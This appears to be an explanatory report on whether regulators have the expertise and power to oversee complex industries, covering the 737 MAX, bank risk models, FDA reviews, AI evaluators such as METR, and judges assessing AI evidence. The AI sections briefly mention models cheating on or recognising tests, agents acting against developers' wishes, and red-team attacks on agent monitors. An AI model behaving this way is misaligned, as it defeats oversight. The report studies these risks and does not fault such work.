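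The slow response in the simulator mattered because federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds.

FAA engineers analyzed MCAS in detail themselves in January 2019, after the first crash. Several said they had not fully understood how it worked until then. According to Gates, the engineers concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when the second aircraft crashed.

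### Ignorance, concealment and overruled experts

The FAA did lack some expertise. The House committee quotes warnings from the Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the 2005 scheme. In 2015, the inspector general also found that FAA staff often recorded paperwork errors instead of looking for serious safety problems. Better training might have led someone to ask how MCAS would behave if its sensor failed. But FAA engineers could not assess a redesign that nobody had told them about, and the analysis in January 2019 suggests that they could understand the software once they had the information and a reason to look.

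The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing denied hiding MCAS and said its employees had repeatedly named it to the FAA and described it as new. The findings of an international panel of aviation authorities fit parts of both accounts. FAA staff knew something about MCAS, but the information was so fragmented, and went to such disconnected groups, that they could hardly recognise the danger. Some of the blame therefore lies with the FAA. The inspector general criticised communication within the agency as well as between the agency and Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA's own test pilots could have told its safety engineers about the redesign.

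In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own experts. The House committee describes disputes over the rudder cables on Boeing's 737 MAX and the lightning protection on its 787. In both, FAA specialists thought the design was unsafe, and managers sided with Boeing. These disputes show that hiring experts is of little use if their managers can ignore them, though they were not about MCAS and do not explain the crashes. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing, too, had ignored warnings from its own engineers.

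Investigators disagreed about how to describe the failure. The House committee called it regulatory capture and argued that if such a dangerous aircraft complied with the rules, the rules were at fault. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old aircraft model. It also found that Boeing's authorised representatives were not independent enough. The committee's senior Republicans, in a statement that AJOT published, also stressed that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that needed re-evaluating.

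### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank funds its loans with borrowed money, including deposits, and with its owners' money, called capital. Capital absorbs losses, so regulators require a minimum amount. Under Basel I, an international agreement from 1988, supervisors sorted loans into a few broad groups and set a fixed requirement for each. A bank needed the same capital to lend to a sound company as to a risky one, which gave it a reason to lend to the risky one at a higher interest rate.

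Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. A bank's model predicts the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that chance into a capital requirement. For an unsecured loan of €100 million, the bank needs about €5.2 million of capital if the default risk is 0.38% and about €6.1 million if it is 0.54%. Banks know their borrowers better than supervisors do, but they also save money when their estimates are low, which is the same conflict as in the economic models of delegation.

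Supervisors had to approve every model, and could do so only after a bank had used it for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters. Supervisors also had no easy way to tell whether a loan officer had left out an unfavourable opinion of a company's managers.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether German banks took advantage of this. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans to it in stages. A company could therefore owe money to two banks at once, one whose estimate of the company's default risk already determined its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not yet do so. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement, although both banks were estimating the same risk and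 should have reached similar answers.

Comparing these estimates with what happened to the borrowers shows that they were much too low, especially for loans that the banks described as safest:

| Reported chance of default within a year | Actual default rate compared with the reported one | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loans | Capital required at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
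| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

At the actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The financial crisis probably caused some unexpected defaults, but the estimates under the new approach were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012. The same banks' estimates for loans they had not yet moved to that approach were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

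The banks had the skill to assess risk. Their approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but underestimated the overall level of risk. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new approach (8.8% on average, compared with 7.9%), which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risks than other banks did for the same company. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans after the switch, and the underestimation was worst among new loans.

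A supervisor could have found the problem without understanding the models, by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but she would have needed data from many loans. Suppose a bank has 200 loans with an average reported risk of 0.06%, the average in the safest group, but the true risk is 0.53%. About one borrower will default in a year. There would be an 11% chance of at least one default even if the bank's estimate were right, so the supervisor could not prove much. With 10,000 such loans from many banks, she would expect six defaults from the reported risk and see about 53. The German central bank was already collecting the data the researchers used, but several years had to pass before anyone could see that the gap was lasting.

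Banks also seem to have understated risk less for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the rating with the bank's own risk estimate. This is weak evidence, since only about 0.1% of the companies had a rating.

The banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, while holding less capital against losses than regulators had intended. The study does not show that any bank failed as a result, and the extra lending may have done some good. The next agreement, Basel III, limits how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. A cruder rule that supervisors can enforce may work better than a precise one that depends on the banks' own estimates.

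### Drug reviewers who redo the analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does much more of the checking itself. A company that wants to sell a new drug normally submits data on each patient in its main trials, along with its own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun that analysis and try others, for example to see whether the result depends on how the company counted patients who dropped out. They usually have the original plan for the trial, so they can tell if the company has switched to a more flattering measure of success. Few other regulators reanalyze patient data. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on companies' analyses and did not begin a pilot with raw data until 2022.

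*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) shows how much difference access to the full evidence can make. It covers 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. FDA reviewers had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. In medical journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because 22 of the 36 trials not judged positive were left unpublished and 11 were presented favourably. A doctor who read only the journals would have been misled, however much she knew about medicine. But the FDA had approved all 12 drugs, so the study does not show that seeing the full evidence led its reviewers to better decisions.

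This capacity is expensive. The FDA employs thousands of people to regulate medicines for humans, which costs about $2 billion a year. Companies pay roughly two-thirds of this through fees. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines in return.

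Critics say that the fees encourage the FDA to treat companies as customers. Companies owe the fee even if the FDA rejects their drug, so the agency gains nothing directly from approving it. However, it negotiates its deadlines and other goals with the industry every five years, and without the fees it would have to dismiss many reviewers. The deadlines may also do harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Reviewers may have rushed these decisions, though the FDA disputed the analysis and few drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

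The FDA's managers can also overrule its experts. In 2021, the agency approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its statistical reviewer thought the evidence too weak. None of the 11 outside advisers who voted had supported using the more favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Senior officials relied on the drug's effect on protein deposits in the brain, which they thought was reasonably likely to help patients. The disagreement was partly about how much uncertainty to accept for people with few other treatments, which is a question of values.

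### Speed, tests, data and pay in AI

These cases are more useful for working out which methods might suit AI than for estimating how often oversight fails, because investigators study disasters far more closely than uneventful approvals. None of the investigators or researchers tested how much regulators knew.

AI changes much faster than aircraft, loans or medicines. If regulators required three years of use before approving an AI model, as bank supervisors did for risk models, most companies would have replaced the model by then. Slower methods might still suit software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims, which an employer or a public office may keep for years. The 737 MAX is a closer comparison for AI products that companies keep updating, because a safety assessment is of little use once the company has changed the product, unless someone tells the assessors.

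Bank supervisors and drug reviewers also have tests that most experts accept. Supervisors can check whether a borrower defaulted within a year, and a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Some AI systems are just as easy to test. The benefits office can investigate a sample of claims and count how many honest people its fraud software flagged. But a chatbot that can write code, give medical advice and discuss politics has no single outcome to measure, and passing a test for one danger is weak evidence about the others. Even an accepted test can rest on a bad assumption, as the four-second rule for pilots did.

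The FDA gets its data because a company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Most AI products need no such approval, so regulators have less leverage to get a company's test results. What AI regulators can demand varies by country. They have one advantage over regulators in aviation and medicine. If they can get access to a model, they can run it thousands of times, including in situations too dangerous to try with passengers or patients. But they may find it harder to act on what they learn. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, whereas a company that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

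Pay is probably a bigger obstacle for AI regulators than for regulators of aircraft, banks and medicines. Since 2016, US law has allowed the FDA to pay some scientists as much as the president's salary, $400,000 a year. Some leading AI researchers earn millions. A regulator doesn't need to hire those researchers, since good testers and statisticians can catch many errors, but it would still have to compete with AI companies for them.

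Fees on AI companies could pay for specialists. Hiring 100 of them at $400,000 each would cost an agency $40 million a year, or $4 million from each of ten companies. That is slightly less than the fee for one drug application. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA's fees, so it can risk offending any one of them, but an agency funded by ten companies would lose a tenth of this money if one stopped paying. It would be safer if the law set the fees and didn't let the companies negotiate them.

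## What AI regulators can check for themselves

Since August 2026, the EU has been able to make AI companies hand over documents and open their models to inspectors. The main public testing bodies in the UK and the US rely on the companies' cooperation. The EU and these bodies all employ people who can run a model and check some of its maker's claims about it. They can check much less when a claim concerns work inside the company, such as how far AI is speeding up the development of its own successors. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining that question at Anthropic in 2026.

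### The EU AI Office and national authorities

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its main powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can request documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

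A few months earlier, the Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Senior posts have been hard to fill. When the Office had about 125 staff, it had hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's institute but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

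National authorities supervise most other AI products. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), they check systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate the systems and impose fines. Banks and police forces may answer to a separate authority. The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. So the AI Office supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a national authority generally supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

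### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation, not a regulator, and companies give it access to their models by agreement. It has about 200 staff, according to an AISI job advert, which is more than the AI Office had before enforcement began. Its grant schemes provided over £34 million for outside research in 2025, according to another AISI advert.

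AISI pays some specialists outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital jobs because it considers that the work needs deep technical expertise in frontier AI. An undated advert on the website Jobijoba does not name the employer but uses the same wording as AISI's own adverts. It offers £145,000 for a senior post, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The allowance more than doubles the salary, but an AI company offering the same person £1 million would still pay about seven times the £145,000 total.

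The institute also has more freedom in how it hires. Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition, which can be slow for someone with several other offers. After the institute asked for help in 2024, the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, agreed to a process for exceptions. The Commission publishes all exceptions it approves above a certain grade and has since extended the approach to other organisations, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, credits the process with bringing in world-class specialists, though her role means she is not a neutral source.

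### The US centre

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The federal government now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing models before they go on sale.

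The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and one of its tasks is to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These duties may make it awkward for its officials to publish an unflattering evaluation of an American model. They may also lack permission to do so, since an executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of the most advanced models with developers and researchers, as senators noted in a letter to the government (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

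The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers this too small for its tasks. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, published by Granted AI, gives a lower figure of $10 million. METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The EU AI Office, a regulator with strong legal powers, gets some of its technical expertise from METR.

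### Testing a company's claim that a model is safe

Suppose a company reports that its new model is safe to release because it cannot break into a well-defended computer network. The company counts a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 5% of attempts, and this one failed all 20. The company submits these results, a description of the test and an account of its safeguards.

A statistician who knows nothing about AI could object that 20 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a dangerous task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. An agency with access to the model can make another 100 attempts, and a model with that success rate would have less than a 1% chance of failing all of them.

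A regulator can repeat a company's test more easily than it can find out whether the model would do better under other conditions. The model may have failed because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and a company that wants to sell the model has little reason to look for better tools. Finding them takes engineers who know what current models can do. The engineers must also notice when a model is cheating or behaving differently because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in how evaluations go wrong among the things an evaluator needs.

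The methods are still developing. In November 2026, CAISSI asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Other parts of the company's claim are hard to test even with access to the model. The agency cannot tell from the model's answers whether the company trained it on similar tests, or whether employees are already using a stronger model. The agency can repeat its tests after the release to check that the company sold the same model it submitted, but by then customers are using the model. METR argued in 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company has it. An evaluator needs the company's internal records to examine that risk.

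### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can test them, and Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this. In its August 2026 report on the risks from its models, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR then examined the question with what Anthropic calls "employee-like" access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, headcount and use of AI. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither asked to try the unreleased models nor were given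 the chance, and that Anthropic could decline their requests. The exercise was therefore closer to an audit of records than to the test of the hacking model.

The various estimates measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | AI's effect on its research | Less than 2 times |
| Private version of the report | AI's effect on its research | Just below 2 times, but possibly more |
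| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | Progress since October 2025 compared with earlier progress | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | Same | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | Same | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |
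| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | How much faster they felt AI made their own work | About 12 times |

METR used its expertise to interpret these numbers. It regarded the staff polls as very loose evidence because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

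But METR could not determine the size of the speed-up. The 95% confidence interval around its benchmark estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, and it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR also criticised the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,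 rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove it.

### What experts saw and the public could not

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but according to the report's redaction summary, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

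One of METR's discoveries required access but almost no expertise. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anyone who could read both versions would have noticed that the public one sounded more certain.

Another discovery depended more on expertise. Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. A reader who had never designed a survey might have accepted the results.

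Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. Publishing that information could do harm if faster AI development is dangerous. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

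AI companies may be more willing to publish evidence about how a model misbehaves than about how they make the next one. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

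A citizen who can't check the evidence can still ask whether METR is trustworthy, as Lupia and McCubbins' model suggests she should. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. METR needs companies' consent for future access, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. But it criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and the company gave it much deeper access from August.

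Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trusted evaluators are not enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. She thinks researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards. By contrast, an auditor can verify a company's accounts in private because accounting methods are already agreed on. The wide range of METR's estimates supports her point.

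### Government evaluators inside companies

American lawmakers have considered giving the government access like METR's. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

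There is some evidence that evaluators with inside access can find problems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents at work, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The evaluators were skilled and the companies had invited them, so a government team might find less at a company that didn't want it there.

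Regulators would need only a small number of people. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter at each of six companies would take about 15 people working 44 weeks a year. Paying each of them $400,000, the most that the FDA can pay some of its scientists, would cost $6 million a year, which is 40% of CAISSI's budget by the larger estimate. The EU AI Office could assign 15 of its 40 safety staff, but they would have little time for anything else. These figures cover only one kind of risk.

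Evaluators with legal backing would have an advantage over METR if companies could not refuse their requests. But if the government kept their findings secret, the public might learn less than it did from METR, which could publish its conclusions. Congress could require a public summary that explains what the government left out and why. It would also have to guard against regulatory capture, particularly if the evaluators hoped to work later for the companies they evaluated.

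The White House has taken a more voluntary approach. Companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent evaluators. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but its members would all benefit from lenient standards.

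### Employment and health regulators, and poorer countries

Most people encounter AI through an employer, a hospital or a benefits office. The officials who oversee these organizations are rarely AI specialists, but they may not need to be. Suppose an employment regulator wants to know whether software that ranks job applicants treats women unfairly. The regulator submits 500 pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's sex. In 60 pairs the software shortlists only the man, in 30 only the woman, and in the rest it treats them alike. Unbiased software would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 such tests.

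The regulator needed access to the software, some statistics and the experience to write realistic applications, but it did not need to know how the model worked. A health regulator could likewise compare an AI system's readings of scans with what doctors later found. Neither test would explain why the software made mistakes, so a specialist might have to help fix them. General regulators could borrow specialists from a central body, if that body had enough.

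Poorer countries find it harder to get both staff and access. Ten specialists on £145,000 packages cost £1.45 million a year, excluding computing power. The EU AI Act's staffing requirement applies to Malta as well as Germany. Outside the EU, a country that provides 0.1% of an AI company's revenue can threaten to ban its products, but the company would lose little by leaving.

Such a country can test models whose weights are public without asking permission, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. It can also use other countries' published evaluations, although these mostly cover risks that worry richer governments. A Kenyan hospital cannot use an American test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons to find out whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Swahili. Kenyan nurses could judge that advice better than most AI researchers in London.

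### Whether regulators lack knowledge or power

Oversight may instead be weak because regulators know enough but lack the power to obtain evidence and act on it. The two versions of Anthropic's August report support this explanation. An untrained official could have spotted the difference by reading both, but even a well-trained one could not have learned what the private version contained from the public version alone. METR had the expertise but could not publish what Anthropic wanted to keep private or compel the company to answer.

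Regulators also need to be able to judge the evidence a company discloses. With the February survey that METR criticised, the company had described its evidence, and the difficulty was recognising that it was weak. The power to demand information also does little for officials who do not know what to request. One of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because it places models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. A regulator who thought of AI models only as products on sale would probably not have asked for that date.

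Experts can sometimes gain access even without legal power. Companies invite METR partly because its approval is valuable, since METR understands the subject and sometimes criticises them. But a company can withdraw the invitation when the findings become damaging, which is when the public most needs them.

In the US and the UK, checks on the largest AI companies are probably limited more by legal power than by expertise, because the specialists already exist but the companies decide what they see. In the EU, where companies must now provide access, the number and skill of the AI Office's staff probably matter more. National authorities that supervise recruitment or benefits software already have some legal powers and can use simpler tests, so a little training in statistics might help them more than hiring a machine-learning researcher.

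METR could not have used power or training to determine whether the speed-up was by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Better methods might make that possible, but AI companies hold much of the data researchers would need to develop them.

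## What judges need to know about AI and how training changes rulings

Judges settle many disputes about AI, but most trained as lawyers rather than scientists. When researchers questioned 400 American judges about the tests for scientific evidence, only about one in twenty could explain some of the most important ones. Training can change how judges rule. US federal judges who took a two-week economics course, partly funded by businesses and conservative foundations, ruled against regulators more often afterwards. No comparable evidence exists yet for courses on AI.

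### What judges have to decide

Some cases depend on evidence produced by AI. Suppose police compare an image of a robber with a million driving licence photos, and the software picks out a man who lives nearby. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, a search of a million photos should produce about 100 false matches, so the match alone is weak evidence against him. If the police had suspected him for other reasons and compared only his photo, the same match would be strong evidence. The judge needs to know how often the software is wrong, whose faces the developer tested it on and how the police used it, but not how it turns a face into numbers.

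In other cases, someone challenges a government decision made with AI. A court usually asks whether the officials followed the law and had proper reasons, which takes mostly ordinary legal skill. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details confidential. The judges had to understand that the software could be biased even if nobody had intended it, though they did not have to decide whether it was.

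Wisconsin's Supreme Court had been more lenient in 2016, when it let judges consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending, as long as the estimate came with written warnings and did not decide the sentence. Such warnings help only if judges can tell how much less weight to give the estimate. Judges also need to notice when human review of a system's recommendations is only a formality. For example, an official who approves 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of two minutes for each.

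Finally, courts interpret the laws that govern AI companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the company can contest this. A judge hearing such a dispute should know that the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. In the US, judges' own understanding has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of accepting a regulator's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

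A judge who is wrong about a face match may send one innocent person to prison. Misinterpreting a law can have wider effects, because the ruling can affect every company the law covers and other judges may have to follow it.

### How well judges understand scientific evidence

Before 1993, many American courts admitted scientific testimony if experts in the field generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court required federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether the field accepts it. The first factor is often called falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove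 wrong. Many states later adopted similar rules.

In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) interviewed a representative sample of 400 state judges about these criteria. Most judges supported the gatekeeping role, but few showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (about 5%) or error rates (4%). They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which let a judge rely on what other scientists think.

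The survey is 25 years old, and the judges answered by telephone, without the written arguments they would get from lawyers in a real case. A judge who can't define an error rate may still see the problem when a lawyer points out that nobody has measured one. But the pattern is awkward for cases about AI, because a company may keep its software secret from other scientists, and a product may be too new for its field to have accepted it. The judge then has to rely on testing and error rates, the criteria that Gatowski and colleagues found judges understood least.

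Judges became stricter after *Daubert* anyway. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a survey of research on judges and experts, describes Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's study of court opinions. The chance that an expert's reliability became an issue rose from between 68 and 71% in the four years before the decision to between 76 and 89% in the four years after it, and judges more often found experts unreliable. Even so, they continued to rely more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria. A change in the rules can therefore change what judges do without first improving their understanding. It may not improve their decisions, because a judge who cannot tell good science from bad may exclude some of both.

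### Proposed US rules for AI evidence

Rule 702 requires a party that calls an expert in a US federal court to show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any AI tools the expert used. The rule does not clearly apply when nobody calls an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

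The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap, asked for public comments and revised it in May 2026. Under the revised draft, anyone who offers AI output in place of an expert's opinion would have to show that it is as reliable as an expert's testimony should be. Normally this would mean calling an expert to explain the system. The committee's notes list several things a judge should consider, which would apply to the robbery case like this:

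| What the judge should consider | In the robbery case |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the people concerned | Did the developer use enough faces of people of the defendant's age, sex and ethnic group? |
| Whether the tests resembled the case | Did the testers use blurred security footage or clear passport photos? |
| What records the system keeps | Can the police repeat the search and get the same result? |
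| Whether independent evaluators have had access | Could a university get a licence to test the software? |
| What the other side knows about the process | Has the defence learnt how many other people the software matched? |

A judge who has never written a computer program could ask all of these questions. They are a good example of oversight competence, since they concern evidence and access more than machine learning. Under the notes, a judge should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain them, but an expert could still persuade her to admit them by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate.

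People who commented on the first draft disagreed about whether courts need such a rule yet. Some saw no problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called the draft overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule originally covered all "machine-generated" evidence and has since been limited to AI.

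Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule instead. US courts generally don't let a witness repeat what another person said outside court as proof that it is true, because the other side cannot question that person. Bellin would apply this rule to statements by AI and use its existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Judges already know the hearsay rule well, which is an advantage of Bellin's approach. However, many of the exceptions rest on reasons to think that a person was telling the truth, and those reasons are little help in judging how often software mismatches faces.

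Neither solution is close to taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. Law360's more recent *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule takes effect, a defendant's protection against a bad face match depends heavily on whether the judge or a lawyer thinks to ask the right questions.

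The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes (fake images or recordings made by AI), but is keeping it in reserve because few courts have reported the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed, less than 2%, had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Judges could report only the fakes that somebody suspected, so the figure excludes any convincing fakes admitted without objection.

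### An economics course that changed rulings

The best evidence that training changes rulings comes from an economics course for US federal judges, which the legal scholar Henry Manne started in 1976. It lasted about two weeks, took place at a beachside hotel and cost the judges nothing. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended. They included Republican and Democratic appointees, among them Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

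*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared each judge's rulings before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The comparison was fair for two reasons. For much of the period, the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assigned cases more or less at random, so judges did not get a different mix of cases after the course.

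Appeals court judges used more economic language in their opinions after the course, although this effect faded. They also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. For every 100 offenders they sentenced, trial court judges sent about six more to prison than they would have without the course.

The result on sentencing is surprising, because the course did not concentrate on criminal law. Ash and colleagues had thought economics might make judges harsher, to deter crime, or more lenient, because prison is expensive. The increase was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs but 4 points for drug crimes, which could be due to chance. One of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, wanted to legalise drugs. If this explains the difference, judges took in some of their teachers' opinions along with the economics.

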